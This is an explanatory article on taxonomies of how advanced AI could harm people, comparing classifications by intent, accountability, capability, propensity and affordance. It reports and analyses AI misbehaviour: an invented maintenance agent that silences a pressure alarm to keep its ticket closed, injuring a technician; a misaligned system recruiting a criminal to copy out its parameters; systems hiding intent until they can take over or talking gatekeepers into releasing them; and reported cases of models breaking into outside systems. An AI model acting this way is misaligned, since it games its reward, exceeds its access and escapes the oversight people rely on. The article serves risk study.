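# Threat-model taxonomies for how advanced AI could harm people

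## What a threat model is and what a classification is for

A threat model for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an account of who or what could cause harm to people, by which steps, using which abilities and exploiting which weaknesses. A threat-model taxonomy sorts these accounts by a stated principle, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Researchers, AI companies and governments draw up taxonomies so that they can study each kind of harm and guard against it.

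Threat models and classifications are both older than AI. Writers on AI borrow the practice of describing an attacker in advance from computer security, and the practice of tracing an injury back to its source from safety engineering. The two fields' vocabularies do not quite match.

### Basic terms and an example

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote line by line. During training, a computer runs the model on data or practice tasks, scores the output, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute part of the uncertainty about AI risk to training, because it leaves developers without a full blueprint of what they have made. Deployment means putting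 a trained model to use, inside or outside the company that made it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser or a company database.

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email and still refuse nearly every request for one, so an assessor who tests the capability learns little about the disposition. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of its 2025 Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models, uses the word "propensity" for a disposition. It also notes in its glossary that one model can exist in many versions, with different tools, further training and safeguards. A finding about a model's capabilities or dispositions therefore applies, strictly, only to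 the version tested.

An invented case illustrates these terms. A water company deploys an agent to handle maintenance tickets. The developer trained it on thousands of practice tickets and rewarded it each time a ticket's status changed to "closed". The company gives it logins to the pump controllers so that it can restart a stalled pump at night without waking anyone. One night a pressure alarm opens a ticket. The agent restarts the pump, but the alarm keeps sounding and reopening the ticket. The agent then uses its login to silence the alarm, and the ticket stays closed. In the morning a technician comes to service the pump, sees that the ticket is closed, and loosens a fitting that is still under high pressure. The fitting flies off and breaks her arm.

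Nobody broke into the system or wished her harm, and the agent sent no command that its login did not allow.

### Threat models in computer security

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which instructs the people who write Internet standards, defines a security threat model as a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource. The description should cover what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have, and how much of the system they already control. It identifies the threats that designers will worry about and explicitly puts others out of scope, since a sufficiently dedicated attacker can get past nearly any defence.

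Rescorla and Korver's model of the Internet assumes that the two computers at the ends of a connection have not been compromised and that the attacker controls almost everything between them. The attacker can therefore read any packet of data, delete it, alter it, or forge one that seems to come from a trusted machine. Rescorla and Korver then sort attacks by the capability each one needs. A passive attack requires only reading traffic, while an active attack requires writing to the network. This small taxonomy has a practical use, because a defence against eavesdropping may not stop forgery.

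A threat that a model excludes can later become the larger problem. In a 2023 working document for Internet engineers, Lazanski objected that protocol designers had assumed endpoints were secure and so had focused for decades on protecting the channel, while attacks on endpoints kept growing. If the water company's security team made the same assumption, it would encrypt the link between the agent and the pumps, but the agent could still send the command to silence the alarm over that link.

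In the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a threat source initiates a threat event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and harm follows. The vulnerability may be a weakness in software, in a procedure or in how an organisation runs itself. Assessors judge how likely an attack is from the adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. For events without an adversary, they use historical evidence and other data. The difference matters because adversaries respond to safeguards by waiting, moving to an easier target, adding resources or changing their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A corroding valve does not respond to safeguards, so past rates are a better guide to valve failures than to burglaries.

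Practitioners often work from a looser scheme. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen security and privacy specialists, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough. None of these questions mentions an attacker, and the signatories list focusing too much on adversaries among the habits that undermine threat modeling.

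### Hazard, event and consequence

Safety engineers begin with the thing that can injure someone. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write product standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the event occurs, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the water company, the pressurised pump is the hazard, the loosening of the fitting is the event, and the broken arm is the consequence. The false "closed" status reduced the technician's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm by removing the reason to check the gauge.

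Engineers disagree about whether incorrect information is itself a hazard. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, includes it among its examples of hazards. The Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* argues that this confuses people, because a wrong display injures nobody directly and belongs to the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. The narrower usage seems cleaner, but under it much of what AI models produce will count as a cause of a hazard rather than as a hazard itself.

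*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) moves the start of the chain back to the model. In Chin's account of weapons risk, the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as the hazard because it can be used for medical research as well as weapons, and so may or may not lead to harm. Chin concedes that this choice is partly subjective. It also makes it easy to mistake a capability score for a measure of risk, which Touzet and colleagues warn against. They treat the score as an input to a risk estimate in units of harm and likelihood, which also requires working out who would use the capability, against what target and by what path.

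Accidents can happen without any part failing, which a chain of hazard, event and consequence can obscure. In *What is STPA?*, Leveson (2013) presents Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding the causes of such accidents. The analyst maps each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives, and asks which commands would be unsafe in which circumstances. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends this to AI systems, which can operate exactly as their developers trained them and still bring about a hazard. The water company's agent did this when it closed a ticket, as its training had rewarded it for doing.

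In this method, a hazard is a state of the whole system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as a state that leads to losses under worst-case external conditions, then turns each hazard into a constraint that forbids that state. One such constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capability and autonomy at all times. For the water company, the hazard is a pump under pressure with its alarm silenced and its ticket closed, and the constraint is that no ticket may close while the pressure reading is high. An engineer can write that rule without deciding what, if anything, the agent was trying to do.

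### Why the European Code speaks of risk modelling

Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to modelling each "systemic risk" they identify, meaning roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's glossary describes this modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. The Commission notes that people often call this "threat modelling", but it avoids the phrase because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

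Chin argues that the word "threat" implies a threat actor, and that some AI risks have no clear one. Touzet and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, treating threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends harm, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist group.

This is a little too neat as a description of security practice. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as threat sources alongside hostile attacks. In its example, a server could go offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some security communities use the word for the person behind it. Writers on AI safety commonly use "threat model" whether or not there is an attacker.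 The wording matters mainly because it affects what an analyst looks for first. An analyst who starts by asking who the attacker is will find nobody at the water company, and may conclude that there is nothing to model.

"Misuse" can cause similar confusion. For ISO/IEC, reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour, including that of children. In AI safety, misuse means harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. A technician who reads "closed" as "safe to open" fits the ISO/IEC definition but not the AI safety one, because the technician intends no harm.

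### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy can help people find risks they have overlooked. Signatories of the Code compile their own list of risks by working through five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A taxonomy can also help people choose safeguards. For intended harm, Chin recommends measures such as checking customers' identity and strengthening security around the model. The recommendations for unintended harm are to analyse what caused past incidents and find better ways to hold people to account. Some classifications focus on responsibility, including an earlier one that Chin summarises, whose six classes range from diffusion of responsibility, through wilful indifference, to weaponisation by a state. At the water company, that approach would lead to the developer who chose the reward, the manager who approved the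 logins, and perhaps the designer of a ticket system in which a silent alarm looks the same as a repaired pump.

A good classification has classes that do not overlap, that together cover everything, and that call for different safeguards. How much each criterion matters depends on how the classification is used. The Commission describes its five types as distinct but sometimes overlapping. Overlap does little harm in a checklist, because a team that reviews the same risk twice loses only some time. It does more harm when someone counts incidents by class, or when two offices each assume that a case belongs to the other.

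A taxonomy can cover every harm simply by including a class labelled "other", but that class says little about the harms in it. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, tried to cover harms with specific categories instead. They judged security's traditional three harms, the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, too narrow for AI. Those three leave out physical injury, for example. They listed more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories and compared the list with over 1,500 recorded AI incidents and the plots of sixteen works of science fiction. They also asked whether removing each category would make some harm impossible to express without losing its moral meaning, and judged that it would for all eleven.

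That result shows only that each category contains something the others don't, so they may still overlap a good deal. Political oppression and fraud, for example, each appear in the list under both harms to society and harms to individuals. The removal test also covers moral meaning, not safeguards, so two categories could both pass it and still require the same precautions.

Chin's scheme lists measures beside each class, which makes it easy to check whether different classes call for different safeguards. It sorts risks by seven questions. For three of them, one possible answer has no measures of its own, only a reference to those listed elsewhere. Those distinctions may still help someone understand a risk, but they are less useful for choosing safeguards.

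### One list of boxes, or several axes

The simplest taxonomy is a single list in which each case gets one label. Chin's survey of earlier work includes a list of four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or many interacting parties, when no single party is at fault. The water-company case fits misalignment, since neither the developer nor the company wanted alarms silenced. It also fits mistakes, since somebody issued a login with more power than the job required. An analyst who has to pick one of these labels will overlook the facts that support the other.

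An axis is a question used to sort every case, and a taxonomy may use several. Here are Chin's seven axes, with answers for the water company.

| Axis | Question | Water-company case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone mean to cause the harm? | No |
| Competency | Did the AI succeed at something unwanted, or fail at something wanted? | Both: it silenced the alarm and left the fault in place |
| Entity | Did the harm come from people, from an AI system, or from both? | Both: the agent, and the people who chose the reward and issued the login |
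| Polarity | Did it come from one agent or from several interacting? | One |
| Linearity | Did it follow a direct path, or one with feedback and cascades? | Direct |
| Reach | Did it stay with those involved, or spill over to others? | It stayed with those involved |
| Order | Was it a first effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First effect |

Axes are useful for finding gaps. A list that contains "a criminal misuses a model" and "a misaligned agent causes harm" includes both people and machines, but crossing the entity axis with the polarity axis produces two more cases. In one, rivalry between several groups of people causes harm, as when companies cut safety work to keep up with each other. In the other, several AI systems interact and cause harm that none of them would cause alone.

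Chin's axes have two or three values each, which makes 192 combinations, and choosing among them takes a good deal of judgement. Chin works through six risks, and even these classifications are open to argument. For example, Chin codes the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as internalised in reach, a value meant for harm that stays mostly with those directly involved, though most victims of a released pathogen would have no part in the plot. The two answers in the competency row also affect what the company should do. If the problem is that the agent could silence alarms, the company should test what it can do with a controller login before granting one. If the problem is that it could not mend the pump, the company needs a more reliable agent, which might well keep the same login.

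## Classifying by who intends the harm

Most classifications of AI risk start from intent, because measures such as identity checks help only when someone intends harm. Deciding whose intent counts is difficult, since a harmful event can involve a developer, a customer, an intruder and, on some accounts, an AI system with its own aims.

### Cause and timing

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) was what Yampolskiy believed to be the first systematic attempt to classify the ways an AI system could become dangerous. It classifies them by timing and cause. Timing is whether the system acquired its dangerous property before or after deployment. The cause may be someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or a change the system made to itself, which Yampolskiy labels "independently".

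| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier, or a saboteur supplies unsafe training data | A hacker reverses the sign of the objective, so that a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values, or leave no way to correct it | The system mishears a command, or a user gives one without thinking it through |
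| Environment | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A system that improves itself acquires its own goals | A superhuman system removes its safety constraints, or behaves well for years until it can take over |

Yampolskiy grants that a problem can enter both before and after deployment, and that most problems fit more than one cell of the grid. For systems that improve themselves, he finds the line between the two stages very blurry. Even so, *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapts the grid.

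Yampolskiy argues that AI made dangerous on purpose is the worst case, because a malicious designer can build in every flaw that other people produce by accident. He expects such a system to be the hardest to stop. He also thinks this danger is the hardest to dispute, because the objection that a bad side effect may never appear in the finished system doesn't apply to harm the designer intends.

The argument about built-in flaws shows how bad a system could be at most, but not how likely anyone is to build one. It also assumes that a malicious designer would want every flaw, whereas most criminals and armies want a weapon that obeys them, though there are exceptions. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with poison in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. Such a group might not care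 whether it kept control of its weapon. They also point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause a disaster, so malice can matter a great deal even if it is rare.

Yampolskiy's claim about defence holds up better, given the threat shifting that NIST describes among human adversaries. But a system that behaves well until it can take over would also adapt to safeguards, and he puts that system in the "independently" row. His reasoning supports the narrower conclusion that a danger that adapts to safeguards is harder to stop than one that does not, whether it comes from a person or an AI system.

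### Structure and accountability

By 2019 many analysts were dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system going wrong. Much of the cause may lie earlier, in the competition and incentives around the people involved. They give the example of European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The railways may have helped to bring about the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

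AI could change incentives in a similar way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a state that uses AI to track another state's hidden missiles and submarines. The other state, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might then strike early in a crisis, and the fighting need not involve AI.

Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

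Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest identifying structural risks by imagining that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If the level of risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. The result depends on what the analyst is trying to explain. The crash itself looks like an accident, because one engineer might have saved the pedestrian by leaving the braking system on. The pressure on the whole unit looks structural, because another engineer might have given in to it the following month. The test therefore works better for a pattern of events than for a single event.

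Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, found a different gap in Yampolskiy's grid. He had assumed that a system's creators share one intention, but several companies may build systems that interact, each for its own purposes. Their scheme, which covers harm on the scale of a whole society, has six types based on accountability. An analyst sorts a case by working through five questions in order:

1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
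2. Did the creators expect a major effect on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If so, it is type 6, state weaponization.

The 2010 "flash crash" is a real example of type 1. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. Critch and Russell illustrate the next three types with invented stories. A company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks (type 2). An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about offending people, and over several years a large part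 of the population grows distrustful (type 3). Staff warn that a company's automated testing may be harming users, but the company continues because the strategy is profitable and outside auditors cannot understand the system (type 4).

The method comes from fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every possible failure. Since each question has only two answers, every case falls into a category. Critch and Russell admit that this guarantees little. A question irrelevant to harm, such as whether the day of the month is a prime number, would also cover every case.

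A larger weakness is that all five questions concern the creators. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization (type 5) is a delivery drone that someone repurposes to carry explosives. The drone's makers intended no harm, so answering the questions strictly would not put this case in type 5. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the scheme also has no variable for whether humans help to cause the catastrophe, or how many do. The types also depend on what the creators expected, so a well-publicised warning can move the same failure from type 3 to type 4. That seems right for assigning blame, but it is less helpful to an engineer, who has to repair the same fault either way.

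### Later lists compared

Hendrycks and colleagues name four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. An AI race means competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from complex technology and the organizations that build it, as at Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the causes of the four risks as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively. These correspond closely to Yampolskiy's four causes, except that the environmental cause is competition between people rather than cosmic rays.

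The four-part list in Chin's survey comes from Google DeepMind, where Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI). For their purposes, AGI is a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their four areas are:

- Misuse: a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
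- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: several parties interact to cause harm that no change to one person's behaviour or one system would have prevented.

These definitions depend on the developer's intent, so they leave a gap when the developer intends the harm. A government that builds an AI system to kill civilians is itself the developer, so it is not acting against the developer's intent. Yampolskiy's taxonomy has a cell for this case and Critch and Russell's has a type for it, but it fits none of DeepMind's areas well.

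*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a reference work for governments, divides risks into three categories. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and their advisers included nominees from over 30 countries. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. Bengio and colleagues warn that European Union law uses "systemic" differently, for risks of large-scale harm. A biological attack that someone carries out with a model's help would count as malicious use in their scheme and could be a systemic risk under EU law.

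*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats competitive races as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate class. Risk amplifiers, which also include accidents and corporate indifference, make every kind of harm more likely or more severe.

| Classification | A person means harm | An AI system pursues something unintended | Error or unforeseen effect | Competition or many parties |
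|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose | Independently; partly by mistake | By mistake; environment | No class |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponization | Depends on what the creators expected | Bigger or worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Organizational risks | AI race |
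| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | Mistakes | Structural risks |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Misalignment | Accidents, as an amplifier | Systemic risks; races, as an amplifier |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions (loss of control) | Malfunctions (reliability) | Systemic risks |

The classifications are most consistent on people who intend harm, and much less consistent on how to distinguish an AI system with the wrong aims from one that simply fails. Willful indifference fits none of the four columns, because the creators foresee the harm and accept it without wanting it.

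### Four hard cases

Shah and colleagues raise a difficult case in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company. They treat this as misuse combined with misalignment, although their definition of misuse has a user instructing the system, and here the system instructs the person. Who instructs whom affects the choice of safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good when nobody makes a request, but strict security around the parameters helps prevent the theft no matter who starts it.

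A real attack shows a milder mixture of human and machine initiative. Between December 2025 and February 2026, unidentified attackers broke into the computers of a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports, from an analysis by the security company Dragos, that the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out much of the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT models to process what they collected. They had not previously aimed to reach industrial control systems. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude independently identified a gateway near those systems as a potentially critical target and looked for ways in. The attempt failed. "Misuse" is a fair label for the whole attack, since the attackers clearly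 meant to break in, but the model seems to have been the first to target the water controls.

Suppose a saboteur slips harmful examples into a model's training data. Yampolskiy lists this as danger created on purpose before deployment. Months later, a customer makes an ordinary request and the model does something harmful. Neither the developer nor the customer intends any harm, and the behaviour looks like misalignment. Grey and Segerie write that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting training. On Critch and Russell's questions, the case falls under "worse than expected" because the creators expected no serious risk, and the classification omits the saboteur.

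Yampolskiy's timing axis is useful here for identifying when someone had access to the data. Investigators also need to know whether that person intended harm, because a saboteur may respond to a new data filter by choosing examples that pass it.

The classifications differ most on a company that knowingly releases an unsafe system because it fears losing to a rival. Critch and Russell would call this willful indifference, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably put it under the AI race. Under DeepMind's definition, the harm is structural only if no single party could have prevented it by acting differently. It may qualify if a rival was about to release something equally dangerous, but not if the rival was a year behind, because the company could then have prevented the harm by waiting. The classification therefore depends on how close the rival was to releasing a similarly dangerous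 system, which investigators may never learn.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replies that "accident" does not excuse anyone when a company is deploying a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" comes closer to suggesting that no particular person or organisation was at fault. A company facing a lawsuit would therefore have good reason to prefer that label. Criminal law has long separated intention from recklessness and negligence, and most AI classifications would be clearer if they did too.

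The water company's agent silenced an alarm so that its ticket would stay closed. If it knew that its developer would not want the alarm silenced, the case is misalignment on DeepMind's definition. If it did not, the case looks like a mistake. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, and include a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct, which would favour calling this case misalignment. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Unlike the grid agent, the water company's agent had the relevant fact, since the alarm was still sounding, and its training had rewarded it for closing the ticket anyway.

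KTVU's *AI models breaking into companies without human instruction raises alarm* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems while working on assigned problems, though no person had told them to. Whether the break-ins were misalignment or mistakes depends on whether the models knew their developers would object. Bengio and colleagues' category of malfunctions covers both, so it can be applied without settling that question, but it groups very different failures together.

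Shah and colleagues say their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and do not amount to a categorization, which allows for all these cases. They group pathways to harm that call for similar safeguards, and they advise developers to start with both sets of safeguards when a case combines two areas. Against misuse, they propose training models to refuse, restricting access and watching for malicious users. Against misalignment, they propose better supervision during training, and then treating the model as an untrusted insider. Both lists include monitoring and access control, applied to customers to prevent misuse and to the model to guard against misalignment.

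This is a good defence of overlapping areas, and it would satisfy a team choosing safeguards for the water company. But the boundaries still matter, because Shah and colleagues develop safeguards in detail only for misuse and misalignment. They leave out structural risks because many of them need new norms or institutions, and mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error very unlikely and they expect it to work as well on AI. They list four measures against mistakes: making the system more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, deploying it in stages, and using "shields" that check each action. The water company's rule against closing a ticket while the pressure is high would be a shield.

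### Replacing one label with seven answers

Chin describes six catastrophic risks along seven axes instead of giving each a single label. Where the answer on an axis changes from case to case, Chin marks it "variable".

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
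| Cyber offense | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
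| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

Intent separates weapons and cyberattacks from most of the other risks, but not from each other. They differ only on entity, because an AI system could in principle carry out a cyberattack without human involvement. Environmental and geopolitical risks also have the same intent as each other. They differ in that a geopolitical crisis arises less directly, through earlier effects such as rivalry over who develops AI first.

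Cyber offense illustrates the full method. The answer "intentional" leads to disrupting malicious use, in addition to the identity checks and model security already mentioned, and "competent" leads to testing what the model can do. Chin then traces a pathway from hazard to consequences. The hazard is a model that can carry out cyberattacks, though it could also help defenders. The event is an attack by a malicious user, and the consequences may include damage to critical infrastructure, disrupted supplies and international conflict. A developer can intervene early by limiting the model's capabilities, and others can intervene later by strengthening defences or containing the damage. Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent that did not involve modern AI. This malicious program reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

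The Monterrey attack matches Chin's answers on intent. It involved both people and AI, which Chin's answer of "variable" on entity allows. The answer on reach is as doubtful as it was for weapons, since uninvolved households would have suffered if the attackers had disrupted the water supply. An analyst who changed that answer to "externalized" would also assess effects on third parties, which Chin's row for cyber offense does not call for. The seven answers are most useful when an analyst works them out anew for each scenario.

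Chin's answers are sometimes inconsistent. For gradual loss of control, in which society slowly becomes dependent on AI, Chin lists competency as "competent" and order as "first-order" in the summary table but describes both as variable in the text. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the method assigns no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide which of the six risks to deal with first.

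### When a safeguard against misalignment helps misuse

People who sort risks by intent tend to choose safeguards for each class separately. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some methods of reducing misalignment probably increase the risk of misuse. They use "AGI" in a stronger sense than DeepMind does, to mean a hypothetical system superior to humans in virtually all mental abilities.

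The argument starts with two dangers. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from people, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would pursue the goals of some person or group, who could use it to dominate everyone else. Domination requires a long plan, and nobody can carry one out with a system that does not reliably follow instructions, so alignment removes one obstacle to misuse.

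Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this is logically unavoidable. If developers aligned a system with the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm. The risk also depends on how a system responds when its operators' goals change. Under static alignment, a system keeps its operators' present goals, while under dynamic alignment it follows their goals as they change. Dynamic alignment makes it less likely that the system's goals will diverge from its operators', but it also lets an operator redirect the system to a worse purpose. Systems that people can correct involve the same tradeoff. Yampolskiy counts building a system that resists correction as a design mistake, yet a system that accepts correction from its developer may also accept it from whoever takes the developer's place.

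They then examine methods in current use. In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Companies usually aim for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to someone planning an attack. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users get around it with carefully worded prompts, and anyone able to train the model further can remove it cheaply. Another method, representation engineering, changes patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and can make the model more or less honest. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so it is mainly a tool for designers and for people who obtain the parameters.

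The Monterrey attackers relied on commercial models, which supports the claim that a helpful model can serve a malicious user despite its safeguards. The attack does not show how much alignment training added to the danger. A model that ignored instructions would have been little use to the attackers, but no company could sell one, so a fairer test would compare the alignment methods a company might realistically choose to see which helps attackers least. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not make that comparison. They consider only a few techniques and describe the matter as necessarily speculative.

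They also identify measures that should not reduce one risk by increasing the other. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone feeds it hostile input, and they see no equally direct way for it to help a malicious user. Outside risk assessments before deployment, clear liability for harm and less racing between developers should reduce both misuse and misalignment. They are less sure about publishing a model's parameters. This lets independent researchers study how to align the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands, but it also lets anyone retrain the model so that it is no longer harmless.

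## Classifying by ability, inclination and opportunity

Some schemes sort the sources of a risk by what a model can do (ability), what it tends to do (inclination) and what its setting lets it do (opportunity). Publishing a model's parameters, for example, changes who can run it, with which tools and under whose supervision, without making the model more able. Classifications by intent don't account for this change. Security analysts describe human adversaries similarly. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* gives the US Department of Defense's definition of a threat as an adversary with the intent, capability or opportunity to cause loss or damage.

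### The three lists in the European Code

Appendix 1.3 of the Code of Practice names potential sources of systemic risk, which companies must consider when they draw up their own lists of risks. The European Commission sorts these sources into capabilities, propensities and affordances. An affordance is something a model's environment lets it do or reach, such as an account, a computer or a machine.

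| Group | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking; long-range planning; evading human oversight; automating AI research; using tools; controlling physical systems |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; "hallucination", or presenting invented material as fact; discriminatory bias; disregard for the law; harmful resistance to changes in its goals; collusion with other AI systems |
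| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; the way the company releases the model; the level of human oversight; poor infrastructure security; the number of users |

Network access is mainly an affordance, because whoever sets up the model decides whether to connect it. A harmful disposition learned from training data is a propensity, and it is present in every copy of the model's parameters. Embodiment, meaning an AI system's control of a machine that acts on the physical world, appears in two lists because the Commission counts the ability to control physical systems as a capability and access to them as an affordance. A model that has learned to steer a robot arm keeps that ability when it has no arm to steer. A model with a login for a building's water valves has access even if it operates them badly, and its mistakes could flood the building.

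*Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a 2019 proposal, treats physical interaction wholly as a capability, the ability to perceive the environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors such as robotic hands. This works well enough for a robot sold with its software, but less well for a general-purpose model that customers later connect to their own machines. The developer can test how well the model controls equipment but may not know what equipment it will be given.

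The affordance list is the least uniform of the three. It includes the balance between attackers and defenders, the fragility of the surrounding society or ecosystem, and a lack of transparency in the model, none of which is an opportunity in the ordinary sense. Its heading covers these with the words "and other systemic risk sources".

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. The Code requires them to consider propensities and affordances too. But the article also notes that companies must define their risk tiers, the levels that trigger further safeguards, in terms of capabilities. If a company used capabilities alone, a model could gain access to a power grid without changing tier.

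### Can a capable system make its own opportunities?

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) instead distinguishes robot hazards from artificial intelligence hazards by the main source of the threat. A robot hazard comes largely from a machine's physical capabilities, such as those of a vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative. An artificial intelligence hazard comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication, and much less from the actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors) it has at the start. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers. It might hack its way out or talk someone into letting it out. It could then persuade people to act for it, or take over robotic machinery, and use either to develop new technology.

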